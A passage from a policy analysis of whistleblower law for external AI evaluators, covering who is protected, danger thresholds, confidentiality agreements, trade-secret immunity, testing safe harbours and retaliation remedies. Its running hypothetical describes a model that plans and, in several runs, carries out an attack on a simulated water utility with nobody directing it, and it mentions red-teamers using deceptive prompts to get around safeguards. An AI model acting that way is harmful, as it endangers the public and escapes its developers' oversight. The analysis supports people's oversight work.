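- It would protect a "covered person" and not a "covered individual". In federal law "person" normally includes organisations, as it does in the False Claims Act, which lets private parties sue over fraud against the government.
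- It would cover anyone to whom an employer has granted access to a non-public AI system, or to related safety information, under a written agreement.
- "Employer" would include any entity that can influence, through a written contract, the person's work for the developer, whether or not anyone pays.
- A person who qualifies through access could sue in federal court without first complaining to the Labor Department, if the department's process did not suit her case.

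Replacing "individual" with "person" is probably the most valuable change, because it would let the nonprofit claim for its own loss of access and report in its own name. But a testing firm that lost a contract for poor work could then claim that it lost the contract because of a report.

The access rule would cover paid contractors, unpaid partners, embedded evaluators and most auditors. The phrase "has been granted access" also seems to include people whose access has ended. But it could also cover people who are not evaluators, such as a business customer trying an unreleased model or a rival company that borrowed one for a joint test. A drafter could avoid this by requiring that the developer granted access for testing, auditing or assessing safety.

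It is less clear whether the rule covers a colleague at the nonprofit who read the transcript but never used the model. Ganz and Koch's wording would cover her, because it protects third parties that provide services for assessing, managing or addressing critical risk, as well as their employees. An unpaid partner might have to argue that it provides a "service", so the safest statute would protect anyone who meets either test.

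The wider definition of employer needs more work. Independent evaluators insist that they do not work for the developer, and a developer's lawyers could quote them to argue that it is not their employer. The phrase about influence could also cover a charity that funds the evaluator under a grant agreement. A simpler rule would name the developer and forbid it from retaliating against anyone it has given access for testing.

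The amendments also leave unclear whether the bill protects access to a model. The bill bans discrimination in "the terms and conditions of employment", or in a contractor's terms of work, and Gitau and colleagues keep those words. A court could accept that the developer now counts as an employer and still decide that access to a model is not a condition of anyone's employment. The ban should therefore mention access expressly.

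The direct route to court matters because an evaluation could end before the evaluator is able to sue. Under the bill as introduced, a whistleblower complains to the Secretary of Labor and can sue only if the department has not issued a final decision within 180 days. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI lasts four months, and Transluce's lasts six weeks. However, a lawsuit costs more than a complaint, so a small nonprofit might prefer to complain to the department. Letting claimants choose between the department and the court would also avoid arguments about whether the department's process suits them.

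Gitau and colleagues would also protect people who lawfully help another covered person make a disclosure. This could protect a developer's engineer who explains a failed safeguard to an evaluator. But she may do so weeks before the evaluator decides to report anything. To protect her reliably, the statute should cover help given before a report as well as help with one already under way.

### Narrower and wider groups

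A legislature could protect only individual contractors. A California proposal from November 2026 would extend protection to contractors. A rule limited to individual contractors is easy to apply, because a contract and an invoice show who qualifies, and the usual remedies mostly suit them. But it leaves out the staff of METR, Apollo, Transluce and Irregular, who do much of the external pre-release testing. A developer could also avoid the law by hiring organisations instead of individuals.

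Wider coverage also creates work for developers. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) expect it to improve accountability but note that developers may need extra reporting channels and legal arrangements for contractors and third parties. They do not estimate the cost. It is probably small when an evaluator already has a negotiated access agreement, because the parties could add the reporting terms to it.

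The widest plausible rule would protect any researcher who tests a model in good faith, including someone with an ordinary customer account. Bommasani and colleagues write that thousands of people are willing to assess AI risks, far more than developers employ or hire to do it. Sayidali and colleagues worry that a developer can use its terms of service to cut off a researcher who finds something inconvenient, although they accept that breaking those terms can justify closing an account.

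Researchers are hard to identify. A person who loses his account after trying to get weapons instructions from a chatbot could say he was doing research. If he could bring a full retaliation claim, developers would have to defend many ordinary decisions about abuse. Sayidali and colleagues compare the bills unfavourably with the Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which has long rewarded outsiders. But paying an outsider for a tip is much easier than deciding whether a company closed her account because she reported it.

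The best starting point seems to be protecting people who have an access agreement for safety work. They have the most non-public knowledge, and the agreement proves who they are. Independent researchers could have narrower protection, only against lawsuits and account closures that follow a report to the government.

Even this middle position may be hard to pass into law. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, Ganz and Koch report that California's legislators removed protection for evaluation organisations from SB 53 at the last minute. They do not explain who wanted it removed or why.

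### Breaches, dangers and casualty thresholds

A statute can protect reports of lawbreaking, of any danger, or only of dangers above a stated size. The choice matters more for evaluators than for most workers, because a test usually shows what a model can do but often doesn't show whether anyone broke the law.

Breach of law is the clearest standard for which reports to protect, and an evaluator law should include it even where older statutes already do. Ganz and Koch explain that if the older statutes do not cover evaluators, evaluators can use only the new law, so it must repeat the protection for reporting breaches. Grassley's bill covers only breaches of federal law, so a breach of California's SB 53 alone would not count. Gitau and colleagues would add state laws on AI and let whistleblowers report to state regulators and attorneys general. They concede that using a federal statute to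 protect reports about breaches of state law creates some legal complications.

A danger standard covers cases where no law applies. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) collects several existing versions, including the "substantial and specific danger" of Illinois and federal civil-service law. The federal railway statute protects good-faith reports of a hazardous safety or security condition. A 2025 Colorado bill would have covered a "substantial risk to public safety or security", even if the developer had broken no law. The Colorado wording may suit AI tests best, because "risk" clearly includes harm that may never happen and the risk need not be "specific".

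Courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may report a substantial and specific danger, as Sayidali and colleagues write, but the case law does not protect every uncertain warning. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court considered the likelihood, timing and severity of the harm. It would not protect a report of harm that could happen only in speculative or improbable conditions, and a developer would probably argue that many AI risks fit that description.

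SB 53 sets a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Ganz and Koch add that the harm must come from a single incident, so a model that contributed to a hundred small attacks might never qualify. An early draft set the threshold at 100 people, and the Institute for Law & AI criticised it using the example of a model that gives very effective help with conventional explosives. The enacted law has a lower threshold but still lists only certain routes to harm, which do not include a person using conventional explosives on a model's advice.

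A numerical threshold for severity is less precise than it looks. The tester can show that a model completed an attack on a simulated water system, but she cannot determine from any test whether a real attack would injure 40 people or 60. Such a threshold also gives too little weight to likelihood. Suppose one model has a 2% chance of injuring 60 people and another has a 90% chance of injuring 40. The expected number of injuries is 1.2 for the first and 36 for the second, yet only the first could meet SB 53's threshold.

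There is still a case for some limit, which would keep minor complaints away from a small government office and give developers a rough idea of what to expect. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends that capabilities become reportable well before they reach the level at which work should stop. The paper is about reports inside a hypothetical government project, but the same reasoning applies here, because if protection begins only at the level of a catastrophe, the warning may come too late to prevent one.

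The law could also protect reports that a developer broke its own safety policy. Bullock and Arnold objected to a draft of the California report that seemed to protect reports of danger only when the company had also broken its own policy. That requirement would reward companies for weak policies. But protecting reports of policy breaches in addition to reports of danger would help auditors, who often know exactly what the policy requires and whether the company followed it.

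Grassley's bill also covers reports of an "AI security vulnerability," a security lapse that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology by theft or other means. An embedded evaluator who saw that a developer stored a model carelessly could report it without identifying a broken law or predicting injuries.

### "Failure to appropriately respond"

The bill defines an "AI violation" as either a breach of federal law or a "failure to appropriately respond" when a substantial and specific danger threatens national security or the public's health or safety, so it does not protect a report of danger alone. Gitau and colleagues want to delete the words about the response. They say that no other federal whistleblower law has them and that courts would need years to work out what they mean. They also argue that a whistleblower would have to show both a danger and a poor response, and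 that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic.

The problem is real but somewhat smaller than they suggest. The bill protects information about conduct that the person "reasonably believes" is a violation, so she would have to prove only that she could reasonably think the response was inadequate, not that it was. A cosmetic fix would not automatically defeat her claim.

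An external evaluator, however, may find it hard to form even a reasonable belief about the response, because her access may have ended before the developer responded. If she waits to learn more, the launch may happen first. The bill also does not specify who must have failed to respond, though the most natural reading is that it means the developer.

Deleting the words seems right. The best argument for keeping them is that developers often find dangerous capabilities and fix many of them, so if the law didn't mention the developer's response, it might protect a tester for reporting a problem that the developer had already solved. But the ordinary standard mostly handles this already, because a danger that the developer has dealt with is no longer substantial. A court could still consider the developer's response as evidence of whether the tester reasonably believed that a danger remained.

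### Reasonable belief when experts disagree

Ganz and Koch would judge whether an AI whistleblower's belief was reasonable by comparing her with a reasonable person "with a similar level of expertise in equivalent circumstances". Considering expertise can help an evaluator, because a specialist may see a serious warning in a transcript that means little to anyone else. "Equivalent circumstances" should include the evaluator's limited access. A tester who had three weeks with a model should not lose protection if her result is later explained by a fact she could not have seen.

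The standard also requires her, as a specialist, to know that a handful of runs proves little and that a faulty test environment can produce alarming behaviour, as it did in the Irregular test. Recording the number of runs, the settings and the innocent explanations she considered would help her show that her belief was reasonable.

Experts disagree about AI risk, as Hastings-Woodhouse notes, so the exact wording of the test matters. Ganz and Koch ask whether a similar expert "would" believe the same thing as the evaluator, but a developer could easily find an expert who would not. "Could reasonably believe" is safer because it allows for the possibility that competent people may interpret the same result differently.

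Some laws require good faith instead. This standard depends mainly on the reporter's honesty, so it is easier to meet when the science is uncertain, but it can lead to disputes about her motives. Ganz and Koch would protect a report whatever its motive, and even if someone had already disclosed the information. The second protection would have mattered to Irregular, whose staff might not have known whether Google had already told federal authorities about the Gemini intrusions. Under a law that protected only new information, they would have risked reporting without protection.

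### A 2% chance of a catastrophe

Suppose the model planned the attack on a water utility and also, in several runs, carried it out against a simulated one with nobody directing it. The tester tries to estimate the chance that this leads to a disaster in the first year after release. She puts the chance that someone tries to use the model to attack a real utility at 20%, the chance that the safeguards then fail at 50%, and the chance that the attack then seriously injures more than 50 people at 20%. Multiplying these gives a 2% chance of disaster.

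She learned something about the safeguards and the model's skill from her tests, but her other figures depend on attackers and water systems she has not studied. Another expert might put the chance of a serious attempt at 2%, which would reduce the total to 0.2%. Her belief is reasonable if she could honestly and sensibly arrive at an estimate like hers. Whether an overall chance of 2% is enough is a separate question that depends on how the statute describes the danger.

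| Wording | What she must reasonably believe | Is a 2% chance enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of law | The developer broke a law that the statute covers | The figure does not matter; she needs a breach, such as a false public statement about the tests |
| Substantial and specific danger | The model poses a serious and concrete danger | Arguable; the harm is grave and she can describe how it would happen, but the developer will call it improbable |
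| Grassley's bill as introduced | There is such a danger and the response to it was inadequate | As above, and she also needs grounds for criticising the response |
| SB 53's threshold | There is a foreseeable and material risk of catastrophe through a listed route | The harm is large enough and the route fits, but it is unclear whether 2% is "material" |
| Report lowers the probability of catastrophe | Telling the government would make a catastrophe less likely | Yes, if the office could do something about it |

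Safety engineers in other fields would treat a 2% risk as a serious danger. Hastings-Woodhouse cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal that a large core meltdown should happen less than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. A 2% chance in one year is 200 times that rate, though the comparison is loose because the tester's estimate is much less reliable than a reactor calculation. A statute that used the word "likely", as British law does, would probably exclude the tester.

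The proposal in the table's last row comes from H. Wu's paper *AI Whistleblowers*, as described by Hastings-Woodhouse. She explains that the form and timing of an AI danger are hard to predict, so a whistleblower may be unable to prove that the danger is substantial and specific. Under the proposal, the law would also protect a whistleblower who reasonably believes that disclosure would reduce the probability of a catastrophic incident. In the example, the tester might believe that a government warning to water utilities would cut that probability from 2% to 1%.

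This wording fits uncertain evidence very well, but it is extremely broad. Reporting almost any fact about a model's safety might slightly reduce the risk of catastrophe, and a report that lowered it from 0.001% to 0.0009% would qualify. Protection would also depend on which office receives the report, even when the evidence is the same. A tester who doubted that officials there would understand her finding might not reasonably believe that telling them would help.

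A drafter could require a "meaningful" reduction and assume that the office will act competently. A simpler option would probably be to keep "substantial danger", drop "specific", and require courts to weigh likelihood together with severity. The statute could then state that a low probability of very grave harm can be enough.

### Reports that are part of the job

Duty speech is a report that someone makes as part of her normal work. Some laws protect it less or not at all, on the theory that a worker who does what her job requires is not blowing the whistle. This rule may rarely affect an accountant or engineer, but it affects every report an evaluator makes, because she finds dangers only by doing her job. If a law excluded duty speech, a developer could argue that almost everything its evaluators reported was unprotected.

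Ganz and Koch want laws to expressly protect duty speech, meaning reports that employees make as part of their jobs, without extra requirements. Federal civil-service law imposes an extra requirement on employees whose main job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing. They must prove that the agency acted in reprisal for the report, while other employees need only show that the report contributed to the agency's decision. A tester at CAISI might have to meet this stricter standard if a court thought that testing models counted as investigating wrongdoing.

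Unlike section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, Grassley's bill does not mention reports made as part of a person's job. It protects "any lawful act" of providing information through its listed channels. This wording does not exclude an evaluator's routine findings, but a court could still interpret it to exclude them. Adding a sentence stating that protection applies whether or not the report was part of the person's duties would prevent this.

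Protecting duty speech creates a problem specific to evaluators. They constantly deliver critical findings to developers, and any contract that ended after one could lead to a lawsuit, so some developers might invite fewer evaluators. But if the law protected only reports to government, a careful evaluator would have a reason to go to an official before telling the developer, who can usually fix the problem fastest. A reasonable compromise is to protect findings delivered to the developer when they concern a breach or danger serious enough that a report to government would be protected, but not to protect ordinary criticism of a model.

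### False alarms, rivals and leaks

A generous standard will produce warnings about harms that never happen. Bommasani and colleagues say that overly broad criteria for reporting AI incidents can bury important reports among trivial ones, and they suggest starting with a narrow list of harms and widening it with experience. That advice suits mandatory reports from companies better than voluntary ones from evaluators, who are few and have professional reputations to protect.

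A report can be sound even if the harm it warns of never happens. If an office received 50 unrelated warnings, each correctly giving a 2% chance of harm, and nobody acted on any of them, on average one would come true. The other 49 would look like false alarms, although each tester had been right about the risk. The burden of such warnings is the time officials spend on them and any launch they delay without good reason. Nobody appears to have measured either for AI reports.

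Rivals could also misuse the law. The Institute for Law & AI warns that a statute protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let a company obtain a competitor's secrets by hiring its staff. Evaluators pose a similar risk because they may work with several developers, and some have business ties to one of them. The institute suggests protecting reports of danger only if they go to a designated government office that can keep secrets. This would keep technical details from rivals and descriptions of dangerous capabilities from people who might copy them.

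A law that ignores motive would protect a report that a rival encouraged in order to delay a competitor's launch, as long as the belief behind the report was reasonable. This seems acceptable, since a true warning is useful whoever benefits from it, but the office that receives reports could ask reporters to disclose their business interests so that it knows what to check.

Developers may also fear that someone who has leaked secrets to a journalist or a competitor will call it whistleblowing. A statute that lists permitted recipients answers most of this concern. If an evaluator told the Attorney General about a danger and also gave the model's design to a newspaper, the statute would protect only the report. A harder case is an evaluator who learns that the developer is investigating her for a leak and quickly files a report to shield herself. The developer should still be able to end her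 access for the leak if it can prove that it would have done so without the report. OpenAI's dispute with its three dismissed researchers shows how hard it can be for outsiders to judge such a claim.

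## Confidentiality agreements, legal liability and retaliation

Even if a statute covered the tester with the water-utility finding, her confidentiality agreement might still seem to forbid her from reporting it, the developer might sue her, and her nonprofit might lose access to the developer's models. The confidentiality agreement is probably the easiest of these problems to fix by law. Lost access is the hardest, because whistleblower remedies mostly replace lost wages, and many evaluators earn nothing from the developer.

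### Unenforceable clauses and forbidden clauses

A legislature can make a confidentiality clause unenforceable against a protected report, or it can forbid developers from using clauses that discourage such reports. If the clause is unenforceable, the developer can still sue a tester who reports, and she relies on the statute as her defence. If the law forbids the clause, the developer breaks the law by asking her to sign it, even if she never reports anything.

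Senator Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would make confidentiality clauses unenforceable where they waive or alter the rights the bill creates. The same rule would apply to company policies and conditions of employment, and no agreement could force a whistleblower into arbitration before she seeks relief. The Institute for Law & AI considers this approach less controversial than banning such clauses, and notes that section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley already uses it.

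The provision would do little for most evaluators. The bill gives an evaluator rights only against her own employer, so it does not clearly void a promise that she or her nonprofit employer made to the developer. The nonprofit has no rights under the bill, so an arbitration clause in its access agreement would still bind the nonprofit. A safer provision would state that a protected report does not breach any confidentiality agreement, whoever signed it.

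Unenforceable clauses also discourage people who don't know that a court would ignore them, or who don't want to test them in court. GAO's *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, says that workers who want to alert an agency may worry about what their non-disclosure agreements allow. Gitau and colleagues argue that Grassley's clause helps people who know their rights and accept the risk, while a larger group stays silent. They give no figures for either group, but Daniel Kokotajlo's dispute with OpenAI suggests that they are right about the problem. A court might have refused to enforce the lifelong promise OpenAI wanted from him, yet he signed an open letter complaining that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", as Sayidali and colleagues recount. OpenAI apologised and dropped the terms only after the press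 reported them.

### SEC Rule 21F-17

Securities law offers a model for an outright ban on impeding reports to government. Under Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), "no person may take any action to impede an individual" from communicating directly with the Commission's staff about a possible securities violation (eCFR, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*). This includes enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement. The rule makes an exception for certain information about a client's legal representation.

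The rule does not require the "person" to employ the "individual", so it could already help some evaluators. If a developer had misled investors about its safeguards, it could not lawfully use an access agreement to stop a tester from telling the SEC. But the rule covers only communications with the SEC about securities law, so it would not help her take the water-utility finding to an infrastructure agency.

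In January 2024 the brokerage J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay an $18 million penalty under this rule. According to the SEC's *J.P. Morgan to Pay $18 Million for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2024), from March 2020 to July 2023 the firm regularly asked retail clients to sign a confidentiality agreement when it gave them a credit or settlement of more than $1,000. The agreements let clients answer the SEC's questions but not contact the SEC on their own initiative. The firm settled without admitting or denying the findings.

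The case is a close parallel for evaluators because the people who signed were clients, not employees. The clause also resembles one in OpenAI's published excerpts, which lets a tester disclose what a law or court order requires but makes no exception for voluntary warnings. If an AI statute copied the SEC's rule, a developer would probably break the law by using such a clause.

The SEC also objects to clauses that permit reports but weaken the incentive to make them. In May 2026 it brought a case against the retailer Foot Locker, whose separation agreements let former staff take part in SEC investigations but made them give up any whistleblower award, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026). The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) reads the case as a sign that the SEC will keep enforcing the rule under its current chairman, Paul Atkins.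 By the same logic, an AI rule should also forbid clauses that let an evaluator report to government but end the evaluator's access for doing so.

Critics question whether the SEC had authority to write a rule that binds any "person". National Law Review found one decision by a federal court in New York that rejected the challenge. Congress could avoid this dispute by putting the ban in the AI statute.

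Gitau and colleagues propose forbidding employers to impose, maintain or threaten to enforce any agreement that "could reasonably be understood to prohibit or restrict" protected reports. This is a good test because it depends on how an evaluator would read the clause, not on what the developer's lawyers meant. But the ban should cover any "person", as the SEC's rule does, instead of any "employer". Otherwise, it will work for evaluators only if Gitau and colleagues' other amendment, which widens the definition of employer, also passes.

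The statute should also explicitly mention contracts, because most access agreements are individually negotiated non-disclosure agreements. SB 53 as first introduced forbade any "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevented whistleblowing, and the Institute for Law & AI warned that this wording probably missed such agreements.

A ban also needs an agency to enforce it. The SEC has investigators who look for prohibited clauses, but no US agency checks access agreements for them. The statute could require developers to file their standard terms with the office that receives reports. That office could then object to a clause without waiting for an evaluator to come forward. Developers could comply by adding one sentence to each agreement, saying that nothing in it prevents the evaluator or its staff from giving a government body information about a suspected breach or serious danger, with or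 without notice to the developer.

### Trade secrets and the immunity in section 1833(b)

A tester who reports may also face a trade-secret claim, even if they never signed a confidentiality agreement. A trade secret is information that has economic value because its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Details of an unreleased model's design would often qualify. Wrongful disclosure can lead to a lawsuit and sometimes to prosecution.

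The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to an individual who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law" (18 U.S.C. § 1833(b)). An evaluator's employee can therefore show the material to their own lawyer before deciding whether to report. The immunity does not require the individual to work for the owner of the secret, so it is one of the few American protections that an evaluator's employee can use directly against a developer.

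The immunity has several limits that matter to evaluators:

- It requires a suspected violation of law. If the developer has assessed the water-utility finding and broken no rule, the immunity does not cover a report about it.
- It protects "an individual". A nonprofit that sent the transcript to an official in its own name could not safely rely on it.
- It bars claims under trade-secret law and does not mention claims for breach of contract. A developer could still sue over the access agreement and leave the court to decide whether public policy excuses the breach.
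- It covers American officials, so a report to the EU's AI Office or the UK AISI falls outside it.

The word "suspected" eases the first limit, since the tester need not prove a violation. If she thought the developer's public description of its tests was misleading, she could report a suspected breach of SB 53 and include the transcript as evidence. But this option pushes her to present a safety warning as an accusation of lawbreaking, which could make the report less accurate and the dispute more bitter.

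Congress could fix most of this by amending a few phrases so that the immunity covers organisations as well as individuals, contract claims as well as trade-secret claims, and reports of a substantial danger as well as suspected violations. The requirement to report in confidence should stay, because it keeps trade secrets from competitors.

### Legal risk from the test itself

Evaluators can also face legal trouble over how they tested the model. This mainly affects independent researchers, since evaluators with an access agreement normally have the developer's permission. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes three sources of risk.

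The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who accesses a computer without authorisation or exceeds their authorised access. A developer could argue that a researcher violated the Act by using deceptive prompts to get around a model's safeguards. This argument has been weaker since *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that a person does not exceed authorised access merely by using permitted access for a forbidden purpose. A researcher who breaks a usage rule from an ordinary account is probably safe under that decision. The law is less clear for a researcher who gets past a technical barrier.

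Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against people who circumvent technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, which can include software. They can also be prosecuted if they act wilfully and for commercial advantage or private gain, so a paid tester faces a greater risk of prosecution than a volunteer.

The terms of service are the most immediate risk. In early 2024 the terms of several leading developers prohibited many of the techniques red-teamers use, and let the companies close accounts without giving a reason or hearing an appeal. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, with Midjourney suspending the most accounts. They describe one case in detail, in which Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator reproduced copyrighted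 material. The suspended accounts cost hundreds of dollars, and blocks on email addresses and credit cards made it hard to open new ones. They withhold most of the other cases to protect researchers' identities, so outsiders cannot check how many of the suspensions were unfair. They also acknowledge that their sample leaves out researchers whom the rules had deterred.

### Legal and technical safe harbours

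A safe harbour is a promise or rule that good-faith testing within set conditions will not lead to legal action or loss of access. Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers adopt both a legal and a technical safe harbour.

Under the legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to sue or threaten good-faith researchers. It would treat their work as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, make no claim under section 1201, and waive any conflicting terms of service. If someone else sued a researcher, the developer would make it known that the research was in good faith.

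Under the technical safe harbour, an AI company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts. It would also offer a transparent appeals process and reinstate accounts it had wrongly suspended. It would not restrict research to avoid embarrassment.

In return, researchers would test only permitted systems, avoid harming users, delete their copies of other people's data and report flaws promptly. They would also keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

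Longpre and colleagues insist that the company must not be the sole judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith, because it could then withdraw protection from researchers whose findings it disliked. Meta's and Anthropic's policies at the time gave them that power.

The technical safe harbour is harder to run because a developer cannot easily tell researchers from people misusing the model. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or nonprofits could vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse by the people they approve. A developer that will not share control over access could instead let suspended researchers appeal, with independent review. Advance vetting seems better for urgent work, since researchers cannot use the model while an appeal is pending.

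Developers and governments have adopted some of these protections. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic safety research after seeing an early draft of the proposal, though the exact scope remained unclear. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice promise not to retaliate against external evaluators who meet its conditions. In the United States, the Justice Department had already announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. That policy does not stop private lawsuits, and it refers to security flaws, which may not include every dangerous model behaviour.

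Researchers had less success with copyright law. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress declined to exempt research on generative AI from section 1201. The Copyright Office, which advised on the decision, reasoned that researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies' control over their platforms, not from section 1201. If that is correct, a promise about accounts would help researchers more than a copyright exemption.

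Some tests also produce illegal content, and a developer cannot exempt testers from criminal law. Longpre and colleagues recommend that governments provide safe harbours for this work. In November 2025 British ministers proposed one for authorised testers who check whether AI systems can generate child abuse images.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still recommending legal and technical safe harbours to policymakers and developers, so adoption was at best partial by then. They explain that an auditor is usually much smaller than the developer and could be sued if an honest report lowered the developer's share price. Without this protection, it might sensibly refuse to examine the riskiest systems.

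Brundage and colleagues warn against a liability gap, in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for a harm that the audit should have caught. If a careless auditor approved a safeguard that later failed, immunity for the auditor could leave the victims with nobody to sue, especially if the developer could defend itself by citing the audit. An evaluator law can avoid this by protecting reporting without changing liability for careless testing. If a model entered a company's systems during a badly designed test, the company would still have a claim against the tester.

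### Why permission to test is not protection for reporting

The tester with the water-utility finding had permission for every test she ran. Her legal trouble would begin when she told someone outside the company, so a safe harbour for testing would not help her.

The conditions of a safe harbour could even make reporting harder. The model wording of Longpre and colleagues requires a researcher to keep the details of a vulnerability confidential for an agreed period, with no exception for governments. If the period were 90 days and she told an official on the second day, the developer could argue that she had broken the conditions and lost her protection. Longpre and colleagues were writing about tests of released systems. Their waiting period makes sense for publication because it gives the company time to fix a flaw before criminals learn of it, but a confidential report to government does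 not create the same danger. Any safe harbour should say that such a report never breaches the waiting period.

Protection for reporting is incomplete without permission to test. The trade-secret immunity, for instance, does not excuse unlawful access to the material, so a researcher could make a protected report and still face a claim over how she obtained her evidence. Independent researchers need protection for both testing and reporting, while evaluators with an access agreement mainly need protection for reporting.

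### Forms of retaliation against an organisation

A developer can punish an evaluation organisation without affecting anyone's employment. Evaluators already describe pressure to stay on good terms with developers, and most of the actions below would look like ordinary business decisions.

| Form of retaliation | Innocent explanation the developer could give | Evidence that might link it to the report |
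|---|---|---|
| Ending access early | The evaluator broke a security rule | The developer overlooked the same breach by others |
| Not renewing an agreement | The pilot was always going to end | Messages from before the report that planned a renewal |
| Leaving the evaluator out of tests on future models | Another team had more suitable skills | The developer invited all its other past evaluators |
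| Suing over confidentiality or trade secrets | The company must protect its property | Only a government office received the material |
| Pressing funders or other developers to drop the evaluator | Industry contacts talk to each other | Messages that mention the report |

A developer can make an access agreement useless without ending it, for example by answering data requests slowly or cutting the evaluator's free computing credits. The statute should therefore forbid developers from ending, narrowing, delaying or declining to renew access because of a protected report.

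Exclusion from future models is probably the most damaging of these actions and the hardest to prove. Pressure on a funder is also hard to detect, since the nonprofit may learn only that its grant will not continue. Grassley's bill bans "blacklisting" and applies to indirect retaliation, but only where it affects the terms of a person's work. A funder's grant decision does not fit that wording well.

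California's anti-SLAPP law, which guards against suits that punish people for exercising free speech or petitioning government, already gives evaluators some help. If a developer brought a state-law claim against an evaluator over her report to an official, she could ask the court to throw it out early, and the developer would normally have to pay her legal fees if she succeeded. But the suit would continue if the developer could show that it would probably win its claim for breach of contract. An evaluator law would make the anti-SLAPP law much more useful by declaring that a protected report is not a breach.

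Section 1513(e) of title 18, a little-known criminal law that Congress added in Sarbanes-Oxley, also prohibits retaliation against anyone who gives a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence. The penalty is up to ten years in prison. The law does not require an employment relationship, so it could in principle apply to a developer that cut off a nonprofit because a tester went to the FBI. But only prosecutors can use it, it gives the nonprofit no compensation, and it does not cover reports of dangers that involve no federal crime. Because the information must be truthful, the law may not protect a tester whose report was reasonable but wrong.

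### Proving that a report caused the retaliation

Most retaliation cases depend on why the company acted. Sayidali and colleagues cite an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a risky product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. An outsider can't tell from the timing alone which account is right, and she would have trouble proving hers.

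Grassley's bill takes its rules of proof from section 42121 of title 49, a law that protects airline workers. The whistleblower must first show by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, that her report was a "contributing factor" in her employer's action against her. The report must have affected the decision, but it need not be the main reason. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), a Sarbanes-Oxley case with the same rules of proof, the Supreme Court held unanimously that a whistleblower does not have to prove that her employer meant to retaliate.

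If she succeeds, the employer must show by "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have done the same thing without the report. This is a higher standard than a preponderance of the evidence, the ordinary civil standard. If the evidence left a court 60% confident that the developer would have ended a pilot anyway, the developer would win under the ordinary standard but probably lose under the bill. A budget decision made before the report would be much better evidence than an executive's later recollection.

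These rules work well when a developer ends an agreement early. They are weaker when it chooses evaluators for a new model, because it may have ten candidates for two places and a plausible reason to prefer any of them. Requiring developers to record their reasons at the time they drop a previous evaluator would give honest developers evidence to rely on and make it harder for others to invent a reason later.

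Gitau and colleagues would add a presumption modelled on California's SB 497. If an employer took a prohibited action within 90 days of a protected report, a court would presume that the report was the reason unless the employer proved otherwise. The whistleblower would not have to meet the first stage of proof, although close timing is often already strong evidence at that stage.

The 90-day presumption of retaliation would often expire too soon to protect evaluators. If a tester reported a danger on 10 December and the developer chose evaluators for its next model in April, the presumption would have expired on 10 March. If the report was confidential, the developer might not learn of it until after that date. A better rule would start the presumption when the developer learns of the report and keep it in force for 90 days or until the developer next chooses evaluators for a comparable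 model, whichever is later. The statute should also specify whether the developer must rebut the presumption with clear and convincing evidence, because otherwise a court might accept any reasonable explanation.

Whistleblowers could also lose their claims by missing a deadline. The bill bars a lawsuit after six years, or three years after the whistleblower discovers the key facts, whichever comes first. Gitau and colleagues mistakenly say that the later date applies. The bill also normally requires a complaint to the Labor Department before a lawsuit, and it seems to adopt the airline law's 90-day deadline for that complaint along with the rest of the procedure. A nonprofit that waited six months to see whether a developer would invite it back could therefore lose its claim. Congress should write a longer deadline for complaints into the bill.

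### What the Act's remedies are worth to an unpaid evaluator

A whistleblower who wins under Grassley's bill gets her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. The Labor Department or a court may add "any other appropriate remedy".

If a developer cancels a contract under which a self-employed tester would have earned another $100,000, double back pay would give her $200,000 before interest. If the developer instead ends an unpaid nonprofit's access, double back pay would give the nonprofit nothing, because it lost no pay. Reinstatement would not help either, because nobody at the nonprofit had a job with the developer. That leaves compensatory damages and other appropriate remedies, but the nonprofit could not claim even those under the current text.

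Several of the amendments Gitau and colleagues propose concern employees' finances. They want back pay to include equity because engineers at Anthropic report median pay of about $557,000 a year, 44% to 57% of it in equity. A court that ignored equity would leave out about half of such an employee's loss. This change would not help independent evaluators, who should own no equity in the developer. The proposal for workers on visas would also be of limited use to evaluators, since a tester's visa normally depends on the nonprofit that employs them, not the developer.

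The proposed civil penalty would matter more for evaluators, because it does not depend on what the victim earned. An individual who retaliated would pay up to $10,000 for each violation, and an organisation up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum would be $200 million. J.P. Morgan Securities' $18 million penalty would be 0.09% of that revenue. Even a small fraction of the maximum could make a developer hesitate to end an agreement.

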